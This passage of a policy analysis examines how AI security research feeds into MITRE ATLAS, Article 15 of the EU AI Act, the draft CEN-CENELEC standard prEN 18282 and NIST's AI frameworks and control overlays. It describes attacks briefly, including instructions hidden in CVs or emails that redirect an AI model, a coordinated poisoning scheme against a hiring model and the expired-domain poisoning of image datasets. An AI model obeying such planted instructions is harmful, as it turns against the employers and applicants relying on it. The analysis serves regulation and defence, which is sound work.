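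The entry for making adversarial examples, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Craft Adversarial Data*, summarizes the research well. It lists separate methods for attackers with white-box and black-box access, and it notes that an attacker may not care whether people can see the change, which was one of Gilmer and colleagues' main points. It gives no success rates or costs. For example, it lists "black-box transfer" as a method without mentioning that the transfer rates Szegedy and colleagues measured on digits ranged from 2 to 87 percent. An analyst can learn from the entry that such an attack exists, but has to test the company's own model to find out whether it would work.

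ATLAS would be more useful if it recorded the kind of access an attacker needs in a fixed field that buyers could compare across techniques. The entries that mention access do so in the description. Adding the figures for AlexNet and GoogLeNet would not necessarily help, because they describe classifiers that few companies would install today. If ATLAS had included them in 2021, buyers might still be quoting them, whereas the kind of access an attacker needs changes more slowly.

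In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "maturity" label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The label partly addresses the old complaint about unrealistic attacks, because readers can now distinguish laboratory results from real incidents. It applies to the technique in general, so one incident at one company is enough for a technique to be labeled "Realized", whatever protections other companies have.

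ATLAS also publishes case studies, 33 of them by September 2025, which can preserve more of the original conditions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed those available at the time and other attacks described as "real-world", and questioned how much risk many of them showed. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malicious intent, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. The paper argues that companies can often manage these risks with measures cheaper than making the model more robust.

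## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, 2021–2026

The European questionnaire of 2020 was voluntary. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would require companies to defend some AI systems against several of the same attacks. The Council and the European Parliament made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The EU published the final text in July 2024.

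The Act's security duty applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that other EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

The email assistant M from the opening example would normally fall outside both groups. A tool that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III, and an applicant could attack it in a similar way by hiding an instruction to the model in a CV.

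### Two versions of one paragraph

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity paragraph was number 4 in the proposal and is number 5 in the final Act. Both versions state what a system must withstand, how strong its protections must be, and which AI-specific attacks those protections should address.

| | Proposal, April 2021 | Final Article 15(5), 2024 |
|---|---|---|
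| What outsiders must not be able to alter | The system's "use or performance" | The system's "use, outputs or performance" |
| Strength of the protections | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | The same words |
| What the measures must do about attacks | Prevent and control | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control |
| Tampering before release | Data poisoning | Data poisoning, and model poisoning through pre-trained components |
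| Deceptive inputs | Adversarial examples | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Theft of information | Not named | Confidentiality attacks |
| Weaknesses in the model | Model flaws | Model flaws |
| Condition on the list | "where appropriate" | "where appropriate" |

The word "outputs" makes clear that the requirement covers attacks that change individual results without affecting a system's overall performance. If one applicant tricks a hiring tool into ranking him first, the tool may still perform well on the other 5,000 CVs. Under the 2021 wording, its provider could have argued that nobody had altered its performance.

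Model poisoning matters because few companies now train a model from scratch. A provider that adapts a downloaded model can check all of its own training data and still inherit a hidden trigger, like the one that made a classifier misread stop signs with a sticker on them. The 2021 text mentioned poisoning only of the training dataset. Adding "confidentiality attacks" extends the requirement to attacks that reveal training records or copy a model, although the Act does not define the term.

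The three new verbs probably reflect the failure of earlier defences. By 2021 researchers had broken many published protections against adversarial examples, so a provider that planned only for prevention would have been unprepared for a successful attack.

Neither version names prompt injection. The proposal was published a year and a half before ChatGPT's public release, but the final text came after it. The omission probably makes little legal difference. The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model err, and a hidden instruction in a CV fits that description. The first sentence of the Act's cybersecurity paragraph also covers any attempt by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

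The Act names the attacks but omits the conditions under which researchers demonstrated them. It does not specify whether the attacker can see the model's parameters, how many attempts the attacker gets, or how often an attack may succeed. Legislators had good reason to leave these details out, because more than three years passed between the proposal and the published Act, and any figure chosen in 2021 would have described models no longer on sale by 2024.

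### What "where appropriate" does

The phrase allows a provider to skip measures that would make no sense for its system, such as checks for poisoned training data in a system that uses hand-written rules and no training data. A provider that leaves out an appropriate measure still breaks the law.

The provider of the hiring tool decides what is "appropriate", because the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, notes that biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only Annex III systems that currently involve an outside assessment body. A national authority can disagree with the provider later, perhaps after an incident, but the Act gives no measure of "appropriate" to settle the dispute.

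Suppose the provider tests its tool with 100 CVs containing hidden instructions, and ten of the attacks succeed. Article 15 does not settle whether the tool is "resilient". Its first paragraph requires "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity but does not define that level. One country's authority could accept the result, while another's could fine the provider for it. The legislators seem to have known that they lacked a way to measure resilience, because Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

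### From the Act to a committee

The Act relies on harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. The Commission formally asks the European standards organisations, in this case CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write them. Their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied with the finished standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

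The presumption of conformity starts on that day. An authority can still challenge a provider's system, but it has to prove that the system breaks the law. A provider may use its own methods instead of the standard if it shows that they are good enough, but most companies will find the standard cheaper.

Providers of face recognition and other biometric systems may assess their own compliance if they apply harmonised standards in full. Without such standards, they need an outside body to do the assessment.

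The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act became law, and wanted them finished by 30 April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline by more than a year. According to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft cybersecurity standard went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date listed for that stage.

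The committee's Danish secretariat serves 34 national members. Seven, including the British member, are from outside the EU, so people from a country the Act does not bind can help write the text that explains it.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, 2026) is the draft that supports Article 15(5). Its free sample ends at page 13 of about 55 and contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions.

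The committee's contents list follows the Act closely. The first five parts of the chapter on measures cover the five problems named in Article 15(5): data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. Each part has headings for "Prevent", "Detect", "Respond", "Resolve" and "Control", which makes 25 sets of measures. The 2021 wording had three problems and two verbs, which would have produced six sets.

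Before choosing measures, a provider has to describe the system's circumstances, identify its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and decide which risks are relevant. Chapters on testing and documentation follow the measures. The testing chapter includes separate headings for poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests, acceptance criteria, and "life cycle triggers", which presumably determine when a provider must test again.

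The heading "Attacker knowledge assumptions" is especially welcome because none of the earlier European documents described here gave the threat model a fixed place. If the text under it makes providers record what their test attackers knew and could access, readers of the test report could learn much of what Article 15 left out.

The page numbers suggest that the passages on attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria are short. The first shares page 38 with three other headings, and the second shares page 39 with four. In its scope statement, the committee promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protection achieves its goal. Part of a page has room for a rule about how to set a threshold, but hardly for thresholds that suit a hiring tool, a medical scanner and a border camera. Documentation gets about two pages, divided into seven numbered parts. This imbalance could lead an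 assessor to accept tidy files as a proxy for security, although the criteria may also appear in other chapters.

CEN-CENELEC's draft uses "control" in a narrower sense than auditors do, to mean a measure that limits the consequences of an attack over time, not one that prevents or detects it. A company that lists all its existing security controls under the draft's "Control" heading would misfile most of them.

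### Small perturbations and poisoned data

The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake. The committee defines an adversarial example as an input that includes "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" and causes significantly different, unwanted behaviour. The committee's example is an image with artificial noise added, like the panda that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon.

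This definition restores the condition that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised as unrealistic, since real attackers seldom need to keep their changes small.

The definition is also wider than the Act's in that it does not mention an attacker. A smudge on a camera lens that makes a classifier fail would meet it.

The effect of the word "small" in the committee's definition of adversarial examples depends on the chapter on testing. The committee defines "model evasion" more broadly, as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, and the chapter on measures covers both terms. But the heading for tests reads only "Adversarial testing", and a note in the definitions links adversarial attacks to adversarial examples. A provider could therefore run a standard set of tests with tiny changes to the inputs, report a good score, and never test the large, obvious changes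 a real attacker would try first. The committee could prevent this by dropping the word "small".

The committee adapted its definition of data poisoning from a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 27090. It defined the term as an attack on the data used to train a model, then extended it to data used "during inference or retrieval processes". This makes the definition stranger, because a model does not learn from the documents it retrieves during inference, when it is answering questions. The wider wording usefully covers systems that look things up in a company's files. But an attacker who plants an instruction in such a file would seem to commit both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and the two may call for different tests.

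A note to the same definition adds that the attack may be called "data manipulation" in ISO/IEC 19761. That standard sets out COSMIC, a method for measuring the size of software by counting how often data move into a program, out of it, and to and from storage. In COSMIC, "data manipulation" means everything a program does to data apart from moving them. It covers ordinary processing, such as a payroll program's tax calculation, and does not refer to an attack.

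The note also conflicts with the definition it quotes, which expressly excludes movements of data to and from storage. An attacker who inserts false records into a training database is moving data into storage, so the most familiar form of data poisoning is not "data manipulation" under ISO/IEC 19761. Someone probably matched the two words without checking their meaning. The mistake is unlikely to change what any company does, and a public enquiry is meant to catch such errors. The 2020 questionnaire similarly confused model inversion with model extraction, a mistake the committee avoids by listing the two separately. The error in the note is in the free pages, where anyone can spot it, but fewer people will read the other forty-odd pages and notice any mistakes there.

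### Prompt injection gets a name

Unlike the Act, CEN-CENELEC's draft defines prompt injection and distinguishes two kinds. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker embeds them in data that the system processes later, such as documents, web pages or retrieved information. The hidden instruction in a CV is indirect, like the emails to M.

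The distinction affects who has to act. A provider can limit what strangers type into its system or require them to log in, but it has much less control over what is in the documents a customer's staff might open.

The measures for these attacks seem thin compared with the definitions. Data poisoning, adversarial attacks and the other three problems from Article 15(5) take up about 11 pages of measures. "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)" have one heading, which is not subdivided into the five verbs, and at most about a page. The committee may treat prompt injection elsewhere, and many high-risk systems contain no language model. Still, the proportions follow the wording of the law, whose list of attacks comes largely from research on image classifiers.

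### Alternatives, and what the paid text would settle

Two of the four principles in the introduction to prEN 18282 weaken any assurance the standard could give. One is that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks", so the committee aims for an appropriate level of resilience and does not guarantee protection against every attack. This principle is accurate, given the record of published defences.

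The other concerns techniques that are immature or unavailable for some systems. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This protects companies from outdated rules. If a committee had made single-step adversarial training compulsory in 2015, providers might still have to use a defence that multi-step attacks can bypass.

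The permission also complicates the presumption of conformity. If the standard itself allows alternatives, a provider that uses one arguably still follows the standard and keeps the presumption. The law would then presume that a measure the committee has never examined is adequate, based on the provider's own explanation. The provider keeps that explanation in its files for the authorities, and the employer that buys the hiring tool has no general right to read them. The employer does receive the instructions for use, which must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested. The draft also has a heading for these instructions.

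Readers cannot judge how strict this permission is without the paid text, because the introduction does not explain what counts as "reasonably attainable" or how good a justification must be. The free pages also do not show which measures the committee makes compulsory with "shall" and which it only recommends, whether the acceptance criteria contain any numbers, or whether testers must assume an attacker who knows about the defences. The sample also omits the annex that matches the standard's chapters to the parts of the Act they are meant to cover, which would show how much of Article 15(5) the committee claims the standard covers.

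The committee lists no "normative references", which are other documents that a reader must follow to comply. A provider therefore need not adopt any outside test method, and any mandatory testing requirements must appear in the chapter's four pages.

### New dates and a first harmonised standard

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission wanted to link their start date to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards. Under that plan, the pace of JTC 21's work on the standards would have helped determine when the duties applied.

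In the Digital Omnibus of 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council set fixed dates for Article 15 and the other high-risk duties, which apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The legislators blamed late standards and late national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". If the cybersecurity standard is delayed again, providers will have to meet Article 15 without it. The Commission could then write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as the standard.

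The Commission has cited one standard completed by JTC 21. This standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (EN 18286, 2026), sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineers' portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026.

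| Step | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18282, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Began 7 May 2026; German comments closed 15 July |
| Formal vote | Closed 11 June 2026 | No result public |
| Publication | 4 August 2026 | Forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Announced 19 October 2026 | Not yet |

CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result of the enquiry on prEN 18282, so in December 2026 it is still a draft and gives no presumption of conformity. Publication in January 2027, as forecast, looks feasible. EN 18286 was published 194 days after its enquiry ended, and the same interval from the end of the prEN 18282 enquiry on 15 July would end on 25 January. The Commission announced EN 18286's citation 76 days after publication. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard would be in the Official Journal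 by April 2027, about eight months before the Annex III duties begin.

That estimate is probably optimistic. Prickett reported in the trade publication *Compliance Week* that CEN and CENELEC had announced special measures to speed up EN 18286. A standard about management procedures is also easier to agree on than one about tests that researchers still dispute.

Buyers will need to read claims about EN 18286 carefully. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the standard is meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, and that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act. A vendor could truthfully advertise that it follows the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI even if its hiring tool followed instructions hidden in a CV. Article 17 requires the provider to have procedures for testing, but the requirement that the system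 withstand such an attack is in Article 15.

### Routes around the standard

Even after December 2027, many high-risk systems will not need prEN 18282. Parliament and the Council confirmed in the Omnibus that a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The first standard for that route was published on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

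This spares companies two assessments of one product. But an assessor who knows ordinary software may look for unpatched libraries and weak passwords and overlook poisoned data. According to a recital in the AI Act's preamble, the risk assessment under the other law should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind companies by themselves, so much will depend on the assessors.

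A provider that has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years while attacks on it improve. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems sold to private employers have no such deadline. A private employer that wants an exempt system to meet Article 15 has to require this in the contract.

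The Omnibus gives some buyers more information. If a company adapts M, the email assistant, to screen job applications, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and M's developer must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The 40 forwarded files in 100 tries would surely count. Providers must also have written agreements with most suppliers of models and components about the information and access the suppliers will give them. The Omnibus adds fines for breaches of both duties.

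The developer's duty to adapters is stronger than the ETSI standard's recommendation to share test results. But the developer can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn M into a high-risk system. Cautious lawyers will probably add that statement to the standard terms.

### Who should settle what the duty means

Supporters of the standards can point to the ten successful CVs out of 100, which the provider, its customers and 27 national authorities would each judge differently without a common standard. A standard that requires certain tests at certain times, with written assumptions about the attacker, gives inspectors something to check and lets an honest small company know when it has done enough. Legislators gave the lack of standards as one reason for the delay, which is evidence that companies wanted this help.

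Critics object to who writes the standards and who can read them. Parliament and the Council voted on the words "where appropriate", but what those words require of a hiring tool will depend largely on an unelected committee. According to Smith, national bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment on EN 18286, and 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 could also take part. That is open by the standards of private rule-making. But participants have to know that the draft exists, understand it and work on it for months, and a company that sells high-risk AI has more reason to pay for that work than the people whose CVs its product ranks.

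On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the organisations that develop the standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The comment period on the cybersecurity draft had ended four months earlier.

DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft standard prEN 18282 from €149.80 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). That is a small sum for a provider, though it will need several such standards. A rejected applicant, a journalist or a local council might well decide against paying it to learn what the law presumes to be safe. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court held that such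 standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them prevailed. The judgment does not help anyone who wants to comment on a draft, because drafts are not yet harmonised standards.

Copyright makes it harder for purchasing officers to write the standard into contracts. Agencies could copy an Orange Book class straight into a purchase specification, but CEN's members reserve all rights in the text of their standards. A buyer can require conformity with EN 18282 by number but cannot freely copy its tests into a contract. If either the buyer or the supplier has not bought the standard, that party may agree to requirements it has never read.

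Better access would not fix the weakness of the tests themselves, because researchers keep finding stronger attacks. A fixed pass mark would let a provider pass by testing only against old attacks. Without one, the provider chooses its own pass mark, and the presumption of conformity protects that choice.

Neither option is good, but a standard can set strict reporting requirements before anyone agrees on a pass mark. The committee could require every provider to record the version tested, the attacker's access and the number of tries and successes, and to give that record to the customer. Existing methods are mature enough for this. An inspector could verify the record by repeating the test, and the buyer of a hiring tool could decide whether it is acceptable for ten out of 100 hidden instructions to succeed. The committee could add the requirement under the headings on attacker knowledge,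 test documentation and instructions for use.

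## NIST's AI frameworks, 2023–2026

The EU made security a legal duty for high-risk AI before there was a standard for meeting it, whereas the United States began with guidance. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop guidance on managing AI risk. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after three workshops and two drafts. The framework is voluntary and is meant to suit organisations of every size and in every sector.

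### Four functions and very little about attacks

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation assigns responsibility and sets policies. Under Map, it describes the system and its setting and identifies what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides which to deal with first and how.

A hospital that installed M, the email assistant, could follow these steps by putting someone in charge of M, noting that M reads messages from strangers and can open confidential files, having a tester send the 100 emails again, and perhaps removing M's access to patient records. Another hospital could follow the same steps, record the same 40 successes and leave M as it was, because NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Where no law or industry rule sets a limit, NIST asks the organisation to define a reasonable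 one.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists security as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and covers it in less than a page. It names adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common concerns but does not explain how they work. In the matching item under the framework's Measure function, NIST asks organisations to evaluate a system's security and resilience and document the result.

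NIST acknowledged that this evaluation is difficult. It said that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, that organisations can oversimplify or game measurements, and that laboratory results may differ from results in use. It also warned that a developer and the company that installs its system may use different measures, and that the developer may not disclose its own.

NIST gave more specific advice in "profiles", which adapt the framework to one kind of system or setting. The generative AI profile of July 2024 covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. NIST is also revising the 2023 text of the *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's web page. It had promised to formally review that text by 2028.

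### What NIST says about defences

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on AI systems in a taxonomy that NIST first released in January 2024 and replaced with a new edition in March 2025. The taxonomy treats predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, separately from generative AI. For both, the main groups of attack are evasion (which covers adversarial examples), poisoning, and privacy attacks such as membership inference. Generative AI has another group, misuse, in which someone gets around a model's restrictions to do harm.

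With the first edition, NIST warned that no foolproof method existed for protecting AI systems. SecurityWeek reported the warning but swapped the definitions of predictive and generative AI.

Vassilev and colleagues describe several defences against poisoning. A developer can remove suspicious examples before training, search a finished model for hidden triggers, or train many models on separate portions of the data and let them vote. Voting guarantees that the answer will not change if the number of poisoned examples is small enough. If 80 of 100 models choose one answer and 20 choose another, an attacker needs at least 30 poisoned examples to produce a tie, because each example reaches only one model.

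That guarantee requires each model to learn from only a hundredth of the data, which usually makes the models less accurate. It also covers far fewer planted examples than the 250 documents that were enough to poison a language model. The other methods can fail too, because an attacker can make poisoned examples look ordinary, and a search for a small fixed trigger, such as a sticker, may miss a more complicated one. Few defences come with any proof, so a better attack can defeat them.

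In a slide presentation, Vassilev called the taxonomy "a foundational standard" and said NIST maintains it annually. The taxonomy contains no requirements, so it is a standard only in name. NIST has posted corrections to the 2025 edition but was still citing that edition in October 2026.

### Data poisoning becomes a list of controls

NIST tried to connect these attacks to safeguards that organisations already use. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a series of AI overlays to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that NIST chose this approach because AI systems run on ordinary computing infrastructure, and many organisations already have staff and procedures for implementing and assessing SP 800-53 controls.

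The idea for the control overlays came from feedback at a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The profile, which NIST issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It describes results an organisation should achieve, while the overlays are meant to name the individual safeguards.

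In January 2026 NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the first overlay, which is for organisations that use or adapt predictive AI. The drafters matched the taxonomy's attacks and defences to SP 800-53 controls and added notes on applying those controls to AI. They wrote out eleven controls as examples and listed 48 more by name, including some with no obvious connection to attacks on models, such as automatic voltage controls.

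The table shows what seven of the controls would require an organisation to do. The first four are among the eleven examples. The outline gives only the names of the last three, so their descriptions follow the general catalogue.

| Control | What the organisation would do | Weakness against poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Give each person, service and training pipeline only the access it needs | Outsiders can supply data without an account |
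| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Keep an approved record of the model's software, settings and data pipeline | Poisoned data can pass through an approved pipeline |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | Release a model only if it meets measures the organisation has set | A model with a hidden trigger can do well on ordinary inputs |
| SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Watch data and model activity with automated tools and alert staff | A few poisoned examples may look normal |
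| SI-07, integrity | Detect unauthorised changes to software and information | Misses data that somebody poisoned before it arrived |
| SI-10(05), trusted inputs | Accept inputs only from trusted sources and in approved formats | Unworkable where the public supplies the data |
| SR-04, Provenance | Record where components and data came from | A correct record can describe a poisoned source |

Several of these controls would stop real attacks. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that some large image collections were only lists of web addresses, and that an attacker could buy expired domains on a list and change the images they delivered. For $60, they could have controlled about 40,000 images in one collection of 400 million, or 0.01 percent. If the publisher also lists a digital fingerprint of each image, developers can reject any image that has changed. SI-07 and SR-04 point an organisation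 towards that check, although it also rejects images that an honest website has resized.

The hiring example in NIST's outline is harder to secure. The employer uses a model to screen CVs and updates it after interviews and hires. Suppose 50 strong applicants agree to include the same odd phrase in their CVs. Many of them do well at interview, and the updated model learns that the phrase predicts success. A weak applicant can then use the phrase to improve their chances. None of the applicants needs an account, so least privilege would not stop them. Each CV comes from a real person and is in an approved format. The model would still perform well on ordinary CVs and would probably pass its quality test. Examining the training data for unusual phrases might reveal the attack, but no control in the outline specifically requires this.

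Each of the eleven example controls carries codes from the taxonomy, so a reader can trace a safeguard back to an attack. Few documents on the way from research to requirement make that possible. The taxonomy has separate codes for poisoning that ruins a whole model, poisoning that causes errors on a few chosen inputs, and poisoning that plants a hidden trigger. None of the eleven controls carries the codes for hidden triggers, although the stop-sign experiment used that kind of poisoning. NIST's note on automated monitoring mentions poisoning, but the code beneath it is for model extraction.

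NIST's note on preventing data theft quotes the taxonomy's observation that attackers extract more when they already know more. The quotation keeps an important condition of the research, but it comes from the taxonomy's chapter on generative AI, and the overlay is for predictive AI. NIST presented the outline as an incomplete draft and asked readers to look for gaps, so it may fix such problems.

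Changing the codes would not fix a more basic weakness, which is that the drafters did not change the wording of the requirement in any of the eleven controls. They added explanation to the "discussion" that follows each requirement, and for only one control, on vulnerability scanning, they also suggested how often to scan. An assessor who checks only the requirement would therefore check the same thing for an AI system as for a payroll system, and could skip the AI-specific advice.

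NIST also assumed that the organisation already had the catalogue's "moderate" set of nearly 300 controls in place. Five of the eleven examples belong to that set, so a large agency would have six new controls to consider. A small firm that adopted only the overlay would lack most of the protection the drafters assumed. NIST asked for comments on this assumption.

### A late draft and a new name

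NIST planned to issue public drafts of a general volume and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), and to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October the project's web page still offered only the concept paper and the annotated outline. NIST has not finalised any AI overlay, so organisations cannot yet conform to one.

In its 20 October update, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to COSIS. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the change was made to comply with an executive order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The White House announced the order in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST did not change documents it had already issued.

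The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, and it applies only to non-statutory documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In NIST's outline, the term includes a model that uses sensor data to predict when a machine will need repair, whereas most researchers use "superintelligence" for something that surpasses the best human minds.

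A buyer now has to search under both names. Giella found the two terms side by side on the State and Energy Departments' websites, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A supplier might also present COSIS as a new set of rules for unusually powerful systems, although NIST has only renamed the project.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

FIPS 200, a mandatory government standard, requires federal agencies to choose their security controls from SP 800-53. An AI overlay would still be guidance, but once an agency adopted one, its assessors would check the additional controls along with the rest. Agencies can also make guidance binding on their suppliers by putting it into contracts.

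Prosecutors can give weight to voluntary practices without requiring them. In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use when they evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. In *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, Smalley (2026) reported that the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and prescribes no testing method or compliance structure. But companies should be ready to explain to prosecutors how they track risks, what they have authorised their AI to do, and how managers respond to incidents. Prosecutors may credit a serious programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct.

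A company that had worked through NIST's four functions would have records it could use to answer most of those questions. It could not rely on the records alone, because the department does not accept technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" as sufficient evidence that a programme works. That limit is sensible, and stricter than a checklist audit would apply.

State legislators have gone further and offered firms a legal defence, much as Ohio did for data breaches. Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, gave a company a defence if it discovered and corrected a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's AI framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework. The Texas law of 2025 protects a company that discovers a violation through internal review or certain other means,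 if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework.

Following NIST's framework was not enough for either defence, because the company also had to discover the problem. The wording also ties the law to a document that NIST staff can rewrite without a vote in either state, so a revision could add to or reduce the work a company must do to keep its defence. If NIST gives the revision a "Super Intelligence" title, lawyers may have to argue about whether it is still a version of the document the legislators named.

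Courts would find it harder to decide what it means to comply "substantially" with suggestions. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from its framework's companion playbook, and from the overlays, as apply to them. Adopting ten of the profile's roughly 200 actions might be a good choice for a company with a small chatbot, but a judge would have no set threshold for deciding whether that was enough.

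These laws are also less settled than NIST's text. Colorado's legislators postponed theirs before it took effect. In December 2025 the president ordered work on a national AI policy in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Such a policy could displace state rules if Congress enacts one, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. A firm that wants to rely on either defence needs the wording in force when the violation happened, because a summary of the law as first passed may be out of date.

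### "NIST certified" and "NIST compliant"

NIST does not certify products or companies against its AI framework, and it has not authorised anyone else to do so on its behalf. Vendors who describe an AI product as "NIST certified" are therefore claiming an approval that NIST does not give. When an agency uses SP 800-53, its own assessors check the controls and one of its officials decides whether the system may operate.

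Buyers could easily believe the claim, because NIST does help run a certification scheme for cryptographic modules under FIPS 140, the standard behind the IBM 4758's Level 4 rating. A bank's purchasing officer who has seen those certificates might reasonably expect an AI certificate to mean something similar.

The phrase "NIST compliant" is less clear. The AI framework mostly describes good practices rather than setting requirements, and each organisation chooses among them, so two companies can both use it in good faith and do almost none of the same things. The phrase could also refer to SP 800-53 or to the unfinished overlays. A crosswalk between the framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard, does not make it clearer, because a certificate for that standard comes from a certification body and covers only the standard.

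An honest supplier could instead state which version of the framework it used, which items it covered and what its tests found.

### The 136 concerns

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how little security such frameworks provide. Five researchers examined NIST's AI framework, the 2020 European questionnaire, and a toolkit on AI and data protection from Britain's privacy regulator, using the line-by-line method that Stevens and colleagues had applied to PCI DSS. They agreed closely on what counted as a security concern.

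They then scored each concern by multiplying its probability (1 to 5) by its severity (1 to 4), and asked four outside experts to check a selection. They kept a concern if at least three experts accepted it. The study reports 136 concerns, 78 of them in NIST's framework. Most of those involved undefined processes or vague terms, such as "acceptable limits" with no indication of what is acceptable.

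The study claims that NIST's framework leaves 69.23 percent of identified risks "unaddressed". But its formula divides the number of concerns the researchers rated high or extremely high by the total number they found, so the result does not measure how many AI risks the framework fails to cover. A document with one serious flaw and no others would score 100 percent, while one with 50 serious flaws and 50 minor ones would score 50 percent.

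The numbers also do not fit together. The study's counts produce different percentages from the ones it publishes.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Share the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23%, and 56.41% in the discussion |
| European questionnaire | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| British toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

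By the study's own counts, the three documents are almost level, which does not support the reported ranking. The published percentages may be based on different cut-offs from the counts, but both sets of ratings have the same names. One table swaps the totals for NIST and the European questionnaire, and another labels NIST's document as the playbook, a separate companion to the framework. The experts rejected 12 concerns, and the text does not make clear whether the 136 includes them.

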